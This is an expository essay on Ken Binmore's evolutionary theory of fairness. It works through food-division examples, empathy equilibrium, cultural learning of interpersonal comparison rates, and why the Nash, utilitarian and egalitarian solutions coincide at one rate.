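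Only contracts that give each bargainer the same utility in either role pass this test. John and Oskar can still get different amounts from each other. In the food example with a shared rate of four, a contract could give John 6 and Oskar about 9.8 in either role, and neither would gain from another toss. But they are in identical positions, so Nash's theory gives them equal amounts. If the state of nature is also equally good in both roles, Adam's and Eve's gains are equal in empathetic units, which is the egalitarian solution.

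With a shared rate of four, the utilitarian and egalitarian divisions of the food coincide, so enforcement makes no difference. With a shared rate of six, an enforced contract gives Adam 3 units and Eve 9, which are worth 3 and 18 empathetic units, or 10.5 on average. Whoever draws Adam's role would want another toss. Without enforcement, Adam gets about 9.5 units and Eve about 2.5, and each role is worth about 9.5 empathetic units. Behind the veil, John and Oskar would therefore each give up as much as one empathetic unit to have a king who enforces the contract.

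### What Rawls and Harsanyi assume about compliance

Rawls also favours the contract worth 5 to each, but for a different reason. His parties follow the maximin rule, choosing as if they were sure to end up in the worse role, so they compare 2 with 5 and choose 5. Binmore applies the rule to utilities instead of primary goods. Parties who follow it would also turn down a contract worth 100 to Adam and 4.9 to Eve, despite an even chance of the 100. Binmore finds Rawls's reasons for the rule unconvincing and thinks Rawls's other assumptions, combined with ordinary decision theory, would have made him a utilitarian. Skyrms adds that maximin made sense in the early days of game theory, when the standard example was a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but the bargain behind the veil is not such a game.

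Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi to von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. The axiom requires that, for any prospect ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is equally good. Someone who would not accept even the tiniest risk to their basic liberties for a higher income violates the axiom. Rawls gives liberty that kind of priority, so his disagreement with Harsanyi may be about what people can reasonably refuse to trade as well as how cautious they should be.

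Binmore reaches the equal contract without using maximin. John and Oskar maximise their average utility throughout, and they accept 5 only because they can't rely on the contract that would give them 6. The same reasoning applies to dividing Skyrms's cake. Behind the veil, every division gives each person half a cake on average, so someone who cares only about that average has no reason to prefer one division to another. But if the loser can ask for another toss, the two can rely only on equal shares.

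Rawls and Harsanyi both assume that people will honour what they would have agreed to. Rawls says we have a "natural duty" to comply with just institutions, while Harsanyi relies on "moral commitment". Binmore thinks neither is entitled to this assumption. He follows David Hume in holding that promises mean nothing until people have conventions about them, so the first conventions can't come from a promise. The problem is worse when nobody actually made the promise. A theory meant to explain where people's sense of obligation comes from also can't begin by assuming it.

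Some theorists have proposed that evolution gave people an inner mechanism that binds them to their agreements. Binmore asks what evidence there is for such a mechanism and why evolution would not have eliminated it. He points out that nearly all laboratory subjects who play the Prisoners' Dilemma for money are playing hawk after about ten rounds. This shows that goodwill towards a partner often doesn't last. It is weaker evidence about commitment, because people who feel bound by an agreement may stop feeling bound when the other side breaks it.

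Rawls worried about whether people could live with what they had agreed to, a difficulty he called the "strains of commitment". Binmore thinks Rawls should have built his case on this worry and left decision theory alone. If people will bear no strain, every part of the procedure must be self-policing, and the outcome is close to the one Rawls wanted.

Binmore accepts that an enforcer would change the answer. If a modern state's government were all-powerful and benign, and existed only to carry out what people had decided under fair conditions, it would have reason to make utilitarian decisions. But officials have their own interests, and he expects bureaucracies to end up serving the people who work in them. He thinks the real disagreement between utilitarians and egalitarians is about when we can trust an enforcer not to become corrupt.

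It is not always clear what counts as an enforcer. In *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, Binmore (2001) counts strong peer pressure as well as dominant leaders, and says that either would have given us utilitarian norms. He therefore has to assume that in prehistoric bands, two people had to police their own agreements without help from the others. Yet he also says that foragers today laugh at rule-breakers, then stop speaking to them, and finally expel them. These punishments can be part of the agreement itself if it covers the whole band, but if the agreement is between Adam and Eve alone, the rest of the band looks very much like an outside enforcer.

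### Why should anyone get a second draw?

In his comment on Binmore's lecture, Sugden notes that the right to a rerun is one way Binmore departs from Harsanyi and Rawls. In his printed reply, Binmore discusses other matters and doesn't explain why the winner of the first toss should have to agree to another.

A custom that the first coin toss is final can hold without an enforcer, as long as people expect each other to follow it. One of Binmore's own examples shows this. Adam and Eve are on their honeymoon in New York and get separated before deciding how to spend the evening. Adam gets 2 and Eve 1 if both go to a boxing match, Adam gets 1 and Eve 2 if both go to the ballet, and both get nothing if they go to different places. Suppose they had tossed a coin at breakfast and it had come up boxing. Eve would have liked another toss, which would be worth 1.5 to her on average. But if she expects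 Adam to go to the boxing match anyway, she does better to go there and get 1 than to go to the ballet alone and get nothing.

The argument also assumes that a player loses nothing by asking for another toss. If the player instead lost one unit, perhaps in time spent arguing, a contract worth 6 to Adam and 4 to Eve would survive, because a new toss would raise Eve's average from 4 to 5 and the loss from asking would cancel that gain. With a larger loss, even more unequal contracts would survive.

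In the original position, Adam and Eve only imagine that they might have been each other, and no coin is actually tossed. By contrast, luck is real in the food-sharing pacts from which Binmore thinks the original position evolved. Suppose two foragers agree that whoever comes home lucky keeps a utility of 10 and leaves the other with 2. The unlucky one can't ask to have the day again, but has a good reason to accept because the luck may be reversed tomorrow. Binmore holds that animals who meet often and can watch each other can do as well this way as they could with a binding insurance contract.

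Eve has no such reason to accept 2 in the original position. She will remain Eve, so she will never collect the 10 that made the contract attractive behind the veil. This seems a better explanation of why an unequal contract might fail than a right to a second toss, which couldn't turn her into Adam anyway.

Adam also knows who he is, which is a problem for Binmore. Under the contract worth 5 to each, he would gain nothing from another toss, but he would get 10 under the other contract. If he keeps to 5, it must be because Eve expects him to and would stop cooperating if he took more. Under the folk theorem, such expectations can support the equal contract, but they can also support the unequal one, provided that Eve would get less than 2 if cooperation broke down. The absence of an enforcer therefore doesn't select the egalitarian solution by itself. Binmore replies to such worries that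 the procedure for choosing a contract must also police itself, since people will cheat on it whenever they can. But someone willing to cheat on the procedure could refuse to imagine the veil at all instead of asking for another toss.

The derivation is more convincing as an account of how people argue about fairness. Eve can ask Adam whether he would change places with her. If he wouldn't, she has a complaint that he can understand, whether or not anyone has tossed a coin. When both use the same rate, neither would rather be the other under a contract that makes the two roles equally good. Binmore would then need to assume that people take such complaints seriously, and observation could confirm or refute that assumption.

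Equally good roles are still not quite the same as equal gains. For the observer with a rate of four who thought going without food 2 empathetic units worse for Eve than for Adam, the two roles are equally good when Adam has about 7 units of food and Eve about 5. The egalitarian solution, which counts gains from the state of nature, still gives them 8 and 4. Binmore removes this difference by applying the argument about second tosses to the state of nature too, so that the state of nature must also be equally good in either role. But nobody agreed to the state of nature, and John and Oskar can't rewrite it as they can a contract. The condition therefore restricts what they may prefer. It is hard to accept if Adam is strong and Eve is weak, because most people would then rather be Adam when cooperation breaks down.

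## How could cultural evolution set the rate of comparison?

Adam and Eve must bring their rates of comparison behind the veil, because the bargain doesn't supply any. Binmore thinks biology gives people their rates for dealing with relatives, and culture gives them their rates for dealing with everyone else.

### From cousins to strangers

In the 1960s, the biologist William Hamilton explained how a gene can spread by making animals help their relatives. Suppose Adam carries a rare gene that affects how he treats his cousin Eve. The chance is one half that he got it from the parent through whom they are related, one half that this parent's sibling also has it, and one half that the sibling passed it on to Eve, so the chance that Eve carries it is one in eight. A gene that makes Adam help her will spread if she gains more than eight times what he gives up, both measured in expected offspring.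 Under Hamilton's rule, Adam should care about a full cousin one eighth as much as he cares about himself.

Binmore guesses that people estimate how closely they are related to family members from how their family behaves and their own place in it, and that they use this estimate when they compare their situation with a relative's. Offspring provide a common unit for these comparisons, which utils do not.

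But cousins who followed Hamilton's rule would not share a rate. Adam would count one unit for Eve as an eighth of a unit for himself, while Eve would count that same unit as eight units for Adam. They could agree only if they both took the view of someone equally related to both, such as a shared grandmother. These weights also express sympathy, not empathy. Kinship may explain how people came to weigh one person's gains against another's, but not why two people would use the same weights.

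Binmore suggests how the habit could have turned into empathy. Someone who plans for good and bad luck already averages over the lucky and unlucky people he might be tomorrow, and in a family he also averages over the fitness of his relatives. To use the original position, he only has to combine the two by putting another person in the place of one of his future selves.

On Binmore's account, people began to treat strangers like kin partly by mistake. An animal may misread the signs and treat an unrelated neighbour as a sibling, or treat a single meeting as the start of a long relationship. Natural selection usually works against such errors, because behaviour that suits one game tends to be a bad reply in another. But mistaken players occasionally hit on an equilibrium of the game they are really playing, and the behaviour can then last. Binmore thinks that human groups came to treat outsiders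 who married into the clan or were adopted by it as honorary relatives. People who dealt regularly only with kin would have had no other model to follow.

A group has to settle an honorary cousin's degree of kinship by convention, because nobody can work it out from a family tree. The degree may therefore differ between societies, vary with the occasion and change over time. Binmore compares this to language. He thinks all humans inherit the original position, much as they inherit a capacity for grammar, but learn their rates of comparison locally, as people learn French in France and Japanese in Japan.

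People learn their empathetic preferences by imitation. They copy neighbours who seem to be doing well, without needing to know why the habit works. Binmore says they also copy those they admire or respect, who are not always the same people. A village may admire an old woman who always takes the smallest share. The argument that follows depends on people copying those who do well out of bargains.

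### Three time scales

Binmore distinguishes three time scales. In the short run, all preferences are fixed. In the medium run, empathetic preferences adapt while personal preferences stay fixed. In the long run, personal preferences change too.

Suppose Adam and Eve have settled on a rate of four, at which the egalitarian rule, the utilitarian rule and the Nash bargaining solution all give him eight of their twelve units of food and her four. Then the supply doubles to 24 units. In the short run they keep their old rate, so the egalitarian rule gives Adam about 13.2 units and Eve 10.8, while the utilitarian rule gives him 20 and her 4. If they bargained face to face, the Nash solution would give him 16 and her 8. In the medium run, Binmore expects the rate to move until the fair division matches that bargain, which here requires a rate of about 5.7. In the long run, Eve might become less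 cautious about gambling with food. If she came to value every unit equally, as Adam does, face-to-face bargaining would give them 12 each and the rate would fall to one.

A fairness norm is most useful in the short run. As Ślepowroński explains, people can't wait for evolution to find an equilibrium each time their circumstances change, so they need a quick way to choose one. In Binmore's theory, the short run is also the only time when the fair outcome can differ from the one bargaining power would produce. Once the comparison rate has adjusted to the new circumstances, Adam and Eve each get what they could have got without mentioning fairness.

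### Empathy equilibrium

In *Just Playing*, Binmore sets out a test for where the rates settle in the medium run. Suppose Adam and Eve could each convince everyone that they had any empathetic preferences they chose to claim. Each judges their prospects behind the veil by the empathetic preferences they really have. If neither can improve those prospects by lying while the other tells the truth, their two sets of real empathetic preferences form an *empathy equilibrium*. The equilibrium is symmetric if both have the same empathetic preferences.

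Suppose again that there are twelve units of food and an enforcer, and that both bargainers have a rate of six. Telling the truth is then worth 3 empathetic units in Adam's role and 18 in Eve's, or 10.5 on average. If John instead claims a rate of 4.7, the Nash solution for the bargain behind the veil gives him about 5.1 units if he turns out to be Adam and 7.3 if he turns out to be Eve. By his true rate of six, this is worth almost 10.7 on average, so he does better by lying.

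With a shared rate of two, John gains by exaggerating instead. Claiming a rate of about 3.6 raises his average from 6.5 to 6.65. With a shared rate of four, John and Oskar each lose by claiming any other rate, so four is the rate in the symmetric empathy equilibrium.

To see why, suppose John slightly exaggerates how much he values food in Eve's role. The bargain then gives him more food in that role. But his claim also makes him look better off overall, so the Nash solution compensates Oskar, in part by giving Oskar more when he is Eve and John is Adam. The larger the share of John's average that comes from Eve's role, the more his claim inflates that average, and the more compensation Oskar gets. If the share is half, the compensation cancels John's gain. At a rate of six, Eve's role supplies 18 of his 21 empathetic units, so he does better by understating how much he values food in that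 role. He does better by exaggerating it at a rate of two, where her role supplies only 2 of 13 units.

Neither Adam nor Eve has a reason to lie when the gain from being Adam is worth as much as the gain from being Eve. The enforced utilitarian contract is then also egalitarian. It must be the Nash solution too, because two numbers with a given sum have the largest product when they are equal. Binmore therefore concludes that bargaining behind the veil, in a symmetric empathy equilibrium, yields the division that Adam and Eve would have reached face to face.

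The result is the same without an enforcer. When the shared rate is four and John reports it truthfully, his outcome is worth 8 to him in either role. If he claims five, he still gets 8 units as Adam but only about 2.6 units as Eve, which lowers his average to 7.2. If he claims three, he still gets 4 units as Eve but only 6 as Adam, which lowers his average to 7.

This result holds only if the bargainers follow Nash's theory both behind the veil and in front of it. They must also know each other's preferences, have an even chance of either role, and keep the same personal tastes while their empathetic preferences adjust. *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* argues that evolution gave people emotions that draw them towards prosocial behaviour, and denies that moral rules are solutions to Nash's bargaining problem. If such emotions govern how people share, a rate other than the one in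 the empathy equilibrium may last even though somebody could gain by using a slightly different one.

### Why would both have the same rate?

Binmore's result depends on the equilibrium being symmetric, meaning that Adam and Eve have the same empathetic preferences. Suppose that, with an enforcer, Adam has a rate of two and Eve a rate of eight. Neither can gain by lying, so this is also an empathy equilibrium, and it also gives Adam 8 units and Eve 4. The same is true of any two rates in this example that multiply to sixteen. The test therefore determines how they divide the food but doesn't make them agree about how their gains compare. They agree only because Binmore assumes symmetry, which he has to justify by their shared culture.

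A shared rate is plausible if everyone copies the same successful people. Ślepowroński reports Binmore's view that comparisons are very similar among people with similar cultural backgrounds, social status and personalities. A landlord and his tenant may share a language and religion, but they differ in status, and each may learn more from people of their own status.

A related difficulty is what counts as doing well. Suppose that Adam and Eve both have a rate of four and Adam starts to claim a rate of two. He would then get about 9.7 units of food as Adam instead of 8. Under the test, this counts as a loss, because he would get only about 1.7 units if he were Eve, and his average would fall from 8 to 7.5. But he is Adam and eats 9.7 units, so neighbours who copy whoever eats well will copy his claim.

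Binmore's test fits people who change places often. If Adam's role belongs to whoever had the better hunt that day, everyone plays both parts, and someone who understates the value of being Eve loses by it on bad days. The test fits less well when people keep one role for life. If landlords and tenants each imitate the most successful members of their own group, landlords will learn to claim low rates and tenants high ones. If Eve answers Adam's claim of two with a claim of eight, the division returns to 8 and 4 units, and Adam can then gain again by claiming one. The division may stay close to the one Binmore predicts while the rates keep moving apart.

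This would be a serious problem for his account of how people make comparisons. Landlords and tenants would each have a firm view of what was fair and would divide the harvest in a stable way, but they would have no common standard. Imitation would produce a shared rate only if people changed roles or learned from those in the other role.

### Does imitation lead to the equilibrium?

In the food example, the rates converge on four if each bargainer repeatedly calculates the most profitable false rate to claim and then comes to believe it. Both start at six, move to 4.7, then to about 4.3, and so on towards four. But people who copy their neighbours don't make these calculations, so the example doesn't show that imitation would have the same effect.

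Binmore can prove that if empathetic preferences have settled into a symmetric empathy equilibrium, and his assumptions about bargaining hold, the fair division is the Nash solution. He conjectures that social evolution brings people to such an equilibrium, because evolution can stop only at an equilibrium. But evolution may never stop. In a population playing rock, paper, scissors, an increase in rock players makes paper more successful, then the spread of paper makes scissors more successful, and the population can keep cycling through the three strategies.

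The speed of adjustment also matters. If every few years a new crop, a drought or a war changes what Adam and Eve could get, and rates take a generation to adjust, the rates will always be out of date. Binmore claims only that one could predict the rate "under ideal conditions". In his reply to Sugden, who had accused him of relying on rational choice where he needed evolution, Binmore accepts that cultural evolution is hard to model. He defends moving between the rational and evolutionary readings of an equilibrium as fruitful, but concedes that doing so is speculative.

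A proper test would need a model of who meets whom, who copies whom and how often people change roles. Such a model could show whether rates converge, and whether they reach the value in the empathy equilibrium or settle at a different one.

### Did natural selection make our minds alike?

The Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth also used evolution to support comparisons between people, but he tied them to biological rank. Baccini (2025) recounts in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* that Edgeworth weighted each creature's pleasure by a capacity for pleasure that depended on its place in the "order of evolution". He counted a famous gorilla called Mr Pongo as less than one person, then applied the same reasoning to human races, classes and sexes. Edgeworth considered these weights facts about nature, whereas Binmore's indices for strangers are conventions,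 which may track a social hierarchy without showing that anyone feels more than anyone else.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman drew a more egalitarian conclusion from biology in 1995. He thinks people use simulation to judge how much others want something. Adam imagines himself with Eve's tastes and circumstances, and assumes that her reaction would be the same as his. This works only if her mind operates much as his does. Goldman suggested that natural selection has made humans so similar that their minds often do operate alike.

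Schulz (2025) explains the argument in *Intraspecific economics* by comparing minds with livers. Every human needs a working liver, and if there is one best way for a liver to work, selection will push everyone's towards it. Common ancestry has a similar effect, since people differ in only about 0.1 per cent of their genes. How strongly people want things affects what they do, and so their chances of surviving and having children. Selection might therefore have given everyone the same scale of wanting, even though they want different things.

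Schulz finds this unconvincing. Broad similarity is compatible with large differences. One leaf on a sugar maple can be twice as wide as another. There may also be more than one good way to build a mind, just as people in the Tibetan highlands produce haemoglobin differently from other populations. Above all, people learn much of what they want from their culture, and Schulz thinks they may also learn how strongly to want it.

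He finds the same assumption of similarity behind Binmore's explanation of why mothers sympathise with their children, and people with their friends and neighbours. His criticism has some force there, if sympathy has to be accurate to be useful. It has much less force against Binmore's account of how people deal with strangers, because that account already says that culture sets the rate.

### Learning how strongly to want things

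Schulz uses "utility" to mean how strongly people value things, whether or not this affects their choices. He thinks stories can teach people the zero and the unit of a utility scale. A child who learns that pain is unavoidable and pleasure rare acquires a different baseline from one who learns to expect a life without pain. Children can also learn whether to take slight discomfort seriously or to ignore everything short of serious harm. Stoic lectures teach people to keep their feelings in check, whereas the biblical story of Jacob, who tears his clothes and refuses comfort, presents intense grief as normal.

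Schulz assumes that a scale makes no difference to behaviour, so it brings no advantage that would help it spread. He suggests that it can spread along with something useful. For example, a single myth might teach people both how to clear a field and how deeply to feel a loss. People who believe the myth eat better because of the farming method, and they pass on the attitude to loss along with it.

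Schulz built a simple computer model of this process. Ten founding families settle in an area. Each chooses at random one of 100 farming practices, only one of which is the best, and each has its own randomly chosen utility scale, also out of 100. The family whose practice is closest to the best one determines the society's founding myth, which contains both its practice and its scale. Families with better practices are more likely to have children. Children start with their parents' practice and scale, apart from small random changes, and then move towards the myth as they grow up. For the scale, the rule is

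adult scale = initial scale + d(1 − b)(myth's scale − initial scale).

Here b measures how attached people are to what they start with, and d measures how closely they learn the scale along with the farming. If b is one half, a child who starts with a scale of 40 in a society whose myth has a scale of 75 ends up at 57.5 when d is 1, but only at 43.5 when d is 0.2. In each generation, the myth's farming advice also moves a little closer to best practice, while its scale stays the same.

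The range of scales within a society soon becomes narrow. In one run, everybody ended up between 70 and 80, and in another, between 25 and 35. The two societies differed only because of chance, which determined the family that supplied the myth. Schulz concludes that we may be able to compare people within one culture but find it much harder to compare people from different cultures.

Convergence is expected here because the rule moves everyone towards the same fixed number. If b is one half and d is 1, the rule halves the distance from the myth in each generation, and the random changes leave a standard deviation of only about 0.6. Even when d is 0.02 and people close only a hundredth of the gap each generation, the standard deviation settles at about 7. This explains why Schulz found little variation until the link between scale and farming became very weak. The model shows that a useless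 trait can become common if people learn it together with a useful one, but it can't show that people learn intensities of feeling this way. Schulz admits that they may learn only how to express their feelings.

Schulz and Binmore are also explaining different things. Schulz asks why a loss might matter as much to Adam as a similar loss matters to Eve, whereas Binmore asks why they accept the same rate for trading her gains against his. A landlord and a tenant who had learned to grieve with equal intensity might still both take for granted that the landlord's gains count for more. They would share Schulz's scale but bargain at an unequal rate. Conversely, two people might use a single rate whenever they divide food, although one feels everything far more strongly than the other.

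The two mechanisms would also respond differently to success. Schulz's scales can settle anywhere because nobody gains or loses by having one scale rather than another. A rate of comparison affects how much food people get, so people may imitate those whose rates serve them well. But myths could carry rates too. People who learn from a story when to plant might also learn from it how much a hunter's share should count against a widow's. If people learned their rates mainly from such stories, Adam and Eve could easily agree on a rate, which Binmore's test does not guarantee, but they would have no particular reason to agree on four.

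Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, in *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2021), also treat comparisons between people as a matter of convention. Schulz cites the book for the narrower point that science is making felt pleasures increasingly comparable. A convention can give a group a common rate without any prior fact that makes this rate correct, just as drivers can all keep to the left without believing that the left is inherently correct. Binmore agrees that there is no such fact, but he expects bargaining to favour one convention over the others. Unlike drivers, who don't care which side they use as long as everyone uses the same one, Adam and Eve each have a reason to push the rate in a different direction.

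## When do the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian divisions coincide?

At a rate of four, the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian rules all give Adam 8 of the 12 units of food and Eve 4. Whatever the two people's utility functions, there is one rate at which the three rules agree, provided the two can draw lots between agreements and both have something to gain. That rate is the ratio of Adam's gain to Eve's at the Nash bargaining solution. Here Adam gains 8 utils and Eve gains 2, so the rate is 4.

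### A proof for two people

Let n = (nA, nE) be the Nash solution, with gains gA = nA − sA and gE = nE − sE. Suppose the social indices equal these gains, so that wA = gA and wE = gE.

The egalitarian rule then picks n. At n, each person's gain divided by that person's index is 1, so the corrected gains are equal. The pair n is also efficient, because it has the largest product of gains, and any pair that made one person better off without making the other worse off would have a larger one.

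The utilitarian rule takes more work, because we have to show that no feasible pair x has a larger weighted sum than n. Suppose one did. Call the changes from n to x dA for Adam and dE for Eve. The weighted sum would rise by

dA/gA + dE/gE

so this number would be positive. Now let Adam and Eve go only a small fraction t of the way from n to x. The product of their gains becomes

(gA + t dA)(gE + t dE) = gA gE [1 + t(dA/gA + dE/gE) + t² dA dE/(gA gE)].

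When t is small, t² is much smaller, so the last term can't cancel the one before it, and the product is larger than gA gE. But no feasible pair has a larger product than n, so no such x exists, and n has the largest weighted sum.

The converse also holds. Suppose one division is both the egalitarian and the utilitarian choice at some pair of indices, and let k be each person's corrected gain. The corrected gains from any other feasible division add up to at most 2k. Two positive numbers whose sum is at most 2k have a product of at most k², so the original division has the largest product of corrected gains and is the Nash solution.

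In the food example the indices are 8 and 2, and the weighted sum is

(12 − xE²)/8 + xE/2.

Increasing Eve's utility xE raises this sum at a rate of 1/2 and lowers it at a rate of xE/4. The two rates are equal when xE is 2, which corresponds to four units of food.

A diagram with Adam's utility on the horizontal axis and Eve's on the vertical one shows why one number can serve both rules. Binmore reads the ratio wE/wA off the slope of the line from s to n, which here rises by one of Eve's utils for every four of Adam's. (In his 2001 lecture, he gives the ratio this way in one place and inverted in another.) The edge of the feasible set falls at the same slope at n, so giving Eve a little more utility would reduce Adam's by four times as much. An egalitarian considers how much each person has gained so far, while a utilitarian considers the rate at which they could trade further gains. At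 the Nash solution, both ratios are four to one.

### Earlier results and the assumptions behind them

The result is older than Binmore's theory. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, credits Harsanyi with showing in 1959 that two people's utilities can always be rescaled so that the three solutions coincide. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley (1967) built a general theory on this idea in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, published in 1969. He accepted an outcome as the value of a game only if some scaling of the players' utilities made it both equitable (the players share the gains fairly) and efficient (their total utility is as large as possible). For bargaining problems, this gives the Nash solution. Binmore relies on Yaari (1981), *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash*, which he reports as showing that if any two of the three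 solutions coincide, all three do.

The proof assumes that the feasible set is convex, because otherwise Adam and Eve might be unable to go a fraction of the way from n to x. Suppose they have only three possible agreements, worth (10, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 10), get nothing if they disagree, and cannot draw lots. The agreement (4, 4) has the largest product, but no indices make it the utilitarian choice. With equal indices, the lopsided agreements each have a sum of 11, while (4, 4) has a sum of 8. Favouring either person only helps the lopsided agreement that person prefers. If Adam and Eve can toss a coin between the two lopsided agreements, they get 5.5 each on average. This is now the Nash solution, and no other agreement has a larger sum with equal indices.

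Convexity still allows several divisions to tie for the highest utilitarian sum. If Eve valued every unit of food equally, as Adam does, the common rate would be one, and every division that wasted nothing would have the same sum. A utilitarian would then accept the Nash division but have no reason to prefer it to the others.

Yaari's result also needs care when the edge of the feasible set has a corner. Suppose that Adam can't eat more than eight units. The Nash solution is still 8 and 4. At a rate of two, a utilitarian would like to give Adam 11 units, but he can eat only 8, so the utilitarian division is also 8 and 4. The egalitarian division at that rate is about 5.2 and 6.8. With a smooth edge, two of the solutions can't coincide without the third, because only one rate then makes the Nash solution the utilitarian choice.

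The result applies to the version of Nash's solution in which the bargainers are equally skilled. Economists sometimes allow for unequal skill by raising one gain to a power before multiplying the two together. If we square Adam's gain, the solution gives him 9.6 units and Eve 2.4. The egalitarian rule picks that division at a rate of about 6.2 and the utilitarian rule at about 3.1, so no single rate makes all three agree.

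### Changing the supply of food

Suppose the supply rises from 12 units to 21, or falls to 5, while Adam and Eve keep using a rate of four.

| Food | Utilitarian (Adam, Eve) | Nash (Adam, Eve) | Egalitarian (Adam, Eve) | Rate at which all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 4 | about 3.3, 1.7 | 4, 1 | about 2.6 |
| 12 | 8, 4 | 8, 4 | 8, 4 | 4 |
| 21 | 17, 4 | 14, 7 | 12, 9 | about 5.3 |

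With 21 units, there are nine more to share than before. A utilitarian gives all nine to Adam. When Eve has four units, a little more food raises her utility a quarter as fast as it raises Adam's. If each of her utils counts as four of his, the extra food counts equally whoever gets it at that point, and any further food counts for less if it goes to Eve. An egalitarian gives Eve five of the nine units and Adam four. Eve's five units raise her utility from 2 to 3, and this one util counts the same as the four utils Adam gets from his four units. Face-to-face bargaining gives Adam six of the nine and Eve three.

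The Nash division lies between the other two in every row where they differ. At the Nash division of 14 for Adam and 7 for Eve, with a rate of four, Eve's gain is worth about 10.6 of Adam's utils, or 76 per cent of his gain. An extra bit of food is also worth 76 per cent as much to her as to him. These percentages match because Nash's rule makes the ratio of the two gains equal to the ratio of what the next bit of food would add. An egalitarian would therefore move food from Adam to Eve because she has gained less, while a utilitarian would move it from Eve to Adam because it does less for her.

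Real bargainers use both egalitarian and utilitarian arguments. Rachmilevitch gives the examples of someone complaining that it isn't fair for him to gain so little when the other person gains so much, and someone asking for a favour that would be little trouble for the other person and help him a lot. With 21 units, Eve would make the complaint and Adam would ask for the favour. With 5 units they would swap arguments, because the utilitarian rule then gives Eve four units and the egalitarian rule gives her one. Neither rule always favours the cautious person or the bold one, and which rule favours Eve depends on which way circumstances have changed since the rate last fitted.

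Rachmilevitch has also studied whether the Nash solution is closer to the utilitarian or the egalitarian one. In earlier work, he divided the range between those two solutions into two parts and found Nash in the utilitarian part. In his later test, the answer depends on the people's utilities. If these are powers of the share, for example, Nash is closer to the utilitarian solution when the exponents add up to less than one, and closer to the egalitarian solution when they add up to more than one. Adam's exponent of 1 and Eve's of one half add up to more than one, and the Nash division in the table is indeed closer to the egalitarian one.

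With three people, the proof still works, so one set of indices again makes the three rules agree. But at other indices, the Nash division need not lie between the utilitarian and egalitarian ones, as Rachmilevitch shows. Suppose each of 12 units of food is worth 3 utils to Adam, 2 to Eve and 1 to their son Abel. With equal indices, the utilitarian rule gives Adam everything, and the egalitarian rule gives each person about 6.5 utils, which takes about 3.3 units of food for Eve. Nash's rule gives each of them four units. Eve therefore gets more by bargaining than under either idea of fairness, so for her the bargain is not a compromise between the two. This matters if we want to apply the two-person account to a whole foraging band.

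### What happens to fairness when the rate adapts

In Binmore's theory, the mismatch at 21 units is temporary, because people's comparison rate gradually moves to about 5.3. Each of Eve's utils then counts for more, which raises her share from 4 units to 7 under the utilitarian rule and lowers it from 9 units to 7 under the egalitarian rule. Since the same fall in her index helps her under one rule and hurts her under the other, we can't treat an index as a measure of how much a society values someone unless we know which rule the society follows.

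Both rules now match the face-to-face bargain of 14 and 7. Anyone who knows the feasible set and the disagreement point can work out this division without knowing the rate, and has to do so before working out the rate. Binmore accepts the consequence that social evolution, given enough time, will "leach out all moral content" from the original position, and he asks what use a fairness norm is if it only hides an iron fist in a velvet glove.

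His answer is that fairness makes a difference in the short run, before the rate has adjusted to new circumstances. He doesn't think this makes morality minor or temporary, because people meet new problems of this kind all day, such as who should wash how many dishes, and solve them so easily that they don't notice they are doing anything moral. He thinks moral philosophers mostly notice moral rules when people apply them to problems the rules don't suit.

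Enforcement, too, matters only in the short run. With 21 units and a comparison rate of four, the utilitarian contract, which needs an enforcer, is worth an average of 12.5 empathetic units behind the veil, while the egalitarian contract, which doesn't, is worth 12. Once the rate has adapted, both are worth 14.

The claim that fairness eventually makes no difference to the division depends on Binmore's simplifying assumption that every Adam and every Eve face the same feasible set and the same state of nature until something changes for everybody. Suppose instead that the day's catch is sometimes 12 units and sometimes 21. No single rate makes the egalitarian and bargaining divisions coincide on both days. If people settle on a compromise such as 4.6 and follow the egalitarian rule, Eve gets about 3.5 units on a lean day, when bargaining would give her 4, and about 8 on a good day, when it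 would give her 7. Fairness would then affect how much she eats, however long the rate had to adapt.

Binmore could reply that rates can vary with the occasion, so Adam and Eve might have one rate for lean days and another for good ones. But if people divide contexts more finely, each context occurs less often and its rate takes longer to settle. A rate that applies to only one problem also can't help people with a new one, which is what Binmore uses rates for. It seems more likely that people use a few rough rates across many situations, in which case the three rules will rarely agree exactly.

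### Unifying the theories or fitting the weights?

A sceptic might say that none of this is surprising, because the indices are free parameters, and free parameters can make almost any two theories agree.

Taken alone, the egalitarian and utilitarian rules can each select any division of the 12 units that gives both people something, at some interpersonal comparison rate.

| Division (Adam, Eve) | Rate at which an egalitarian picks it | Rate at which a utilitarian picks it |
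|---|---|---|
| 11, 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 8, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 9 | 1 | 6 |

Someone who could choose the rate after seeing the division could therefore use either principle to defend any division on the first list. But the two columns agree only in the row for the Nash division, because the egalitarian rate falls and the utilitarian rate rises as Eve's share grows. No single rate makes both principles endorse 11 and 1, for example. The coincidence is therefore a real property of Nash's solution, which is surprising because Nash derived the solution without comparing people at all.

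The significance of this fact depends on where the rate comes from. Shapley worked backwards from the solution to the rate. In the version of his paper reprinted as *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), he calls comparison between people a "nonbasic, derivative concept" and refers to comparisons implicit in the solution. On this view, a rate of four describes the bargain that Adam and Eve strike, but it can't give anyone a reason to accept it.

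A more traditional utilitarian first decides how much Eve's gains really matter compared with Adam's, and then divides the food. If he concludes that the rate is six, he gives Eve 9 units, while an egalitarian who agrees with him about the rate gives her about 2.5. They would agree on the division if the rate were four, but this doesn't resolve their disagreement, because neither believes that it is four. Binmore's complaint in *Egalitarianism versus Utilitarianism* doesn't apply to them, since they have already settled how to compare people.

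Agreement at one supply of food also doesn't carry over to another. A utilitarian and an egalitarian who both accept a rate of four will agree on how to divide 12 units but not 21, where one would give Eve 4 units and the other 9. According to the theorem, the two sides can find a common standard for each situation, but if they hold that standard fixed, as most utilitarians and egalitarians would, they will disagree as soon as the situation changes. Arguments over policy are usually about such changes, for example a new tax, a new crop or a shortage.

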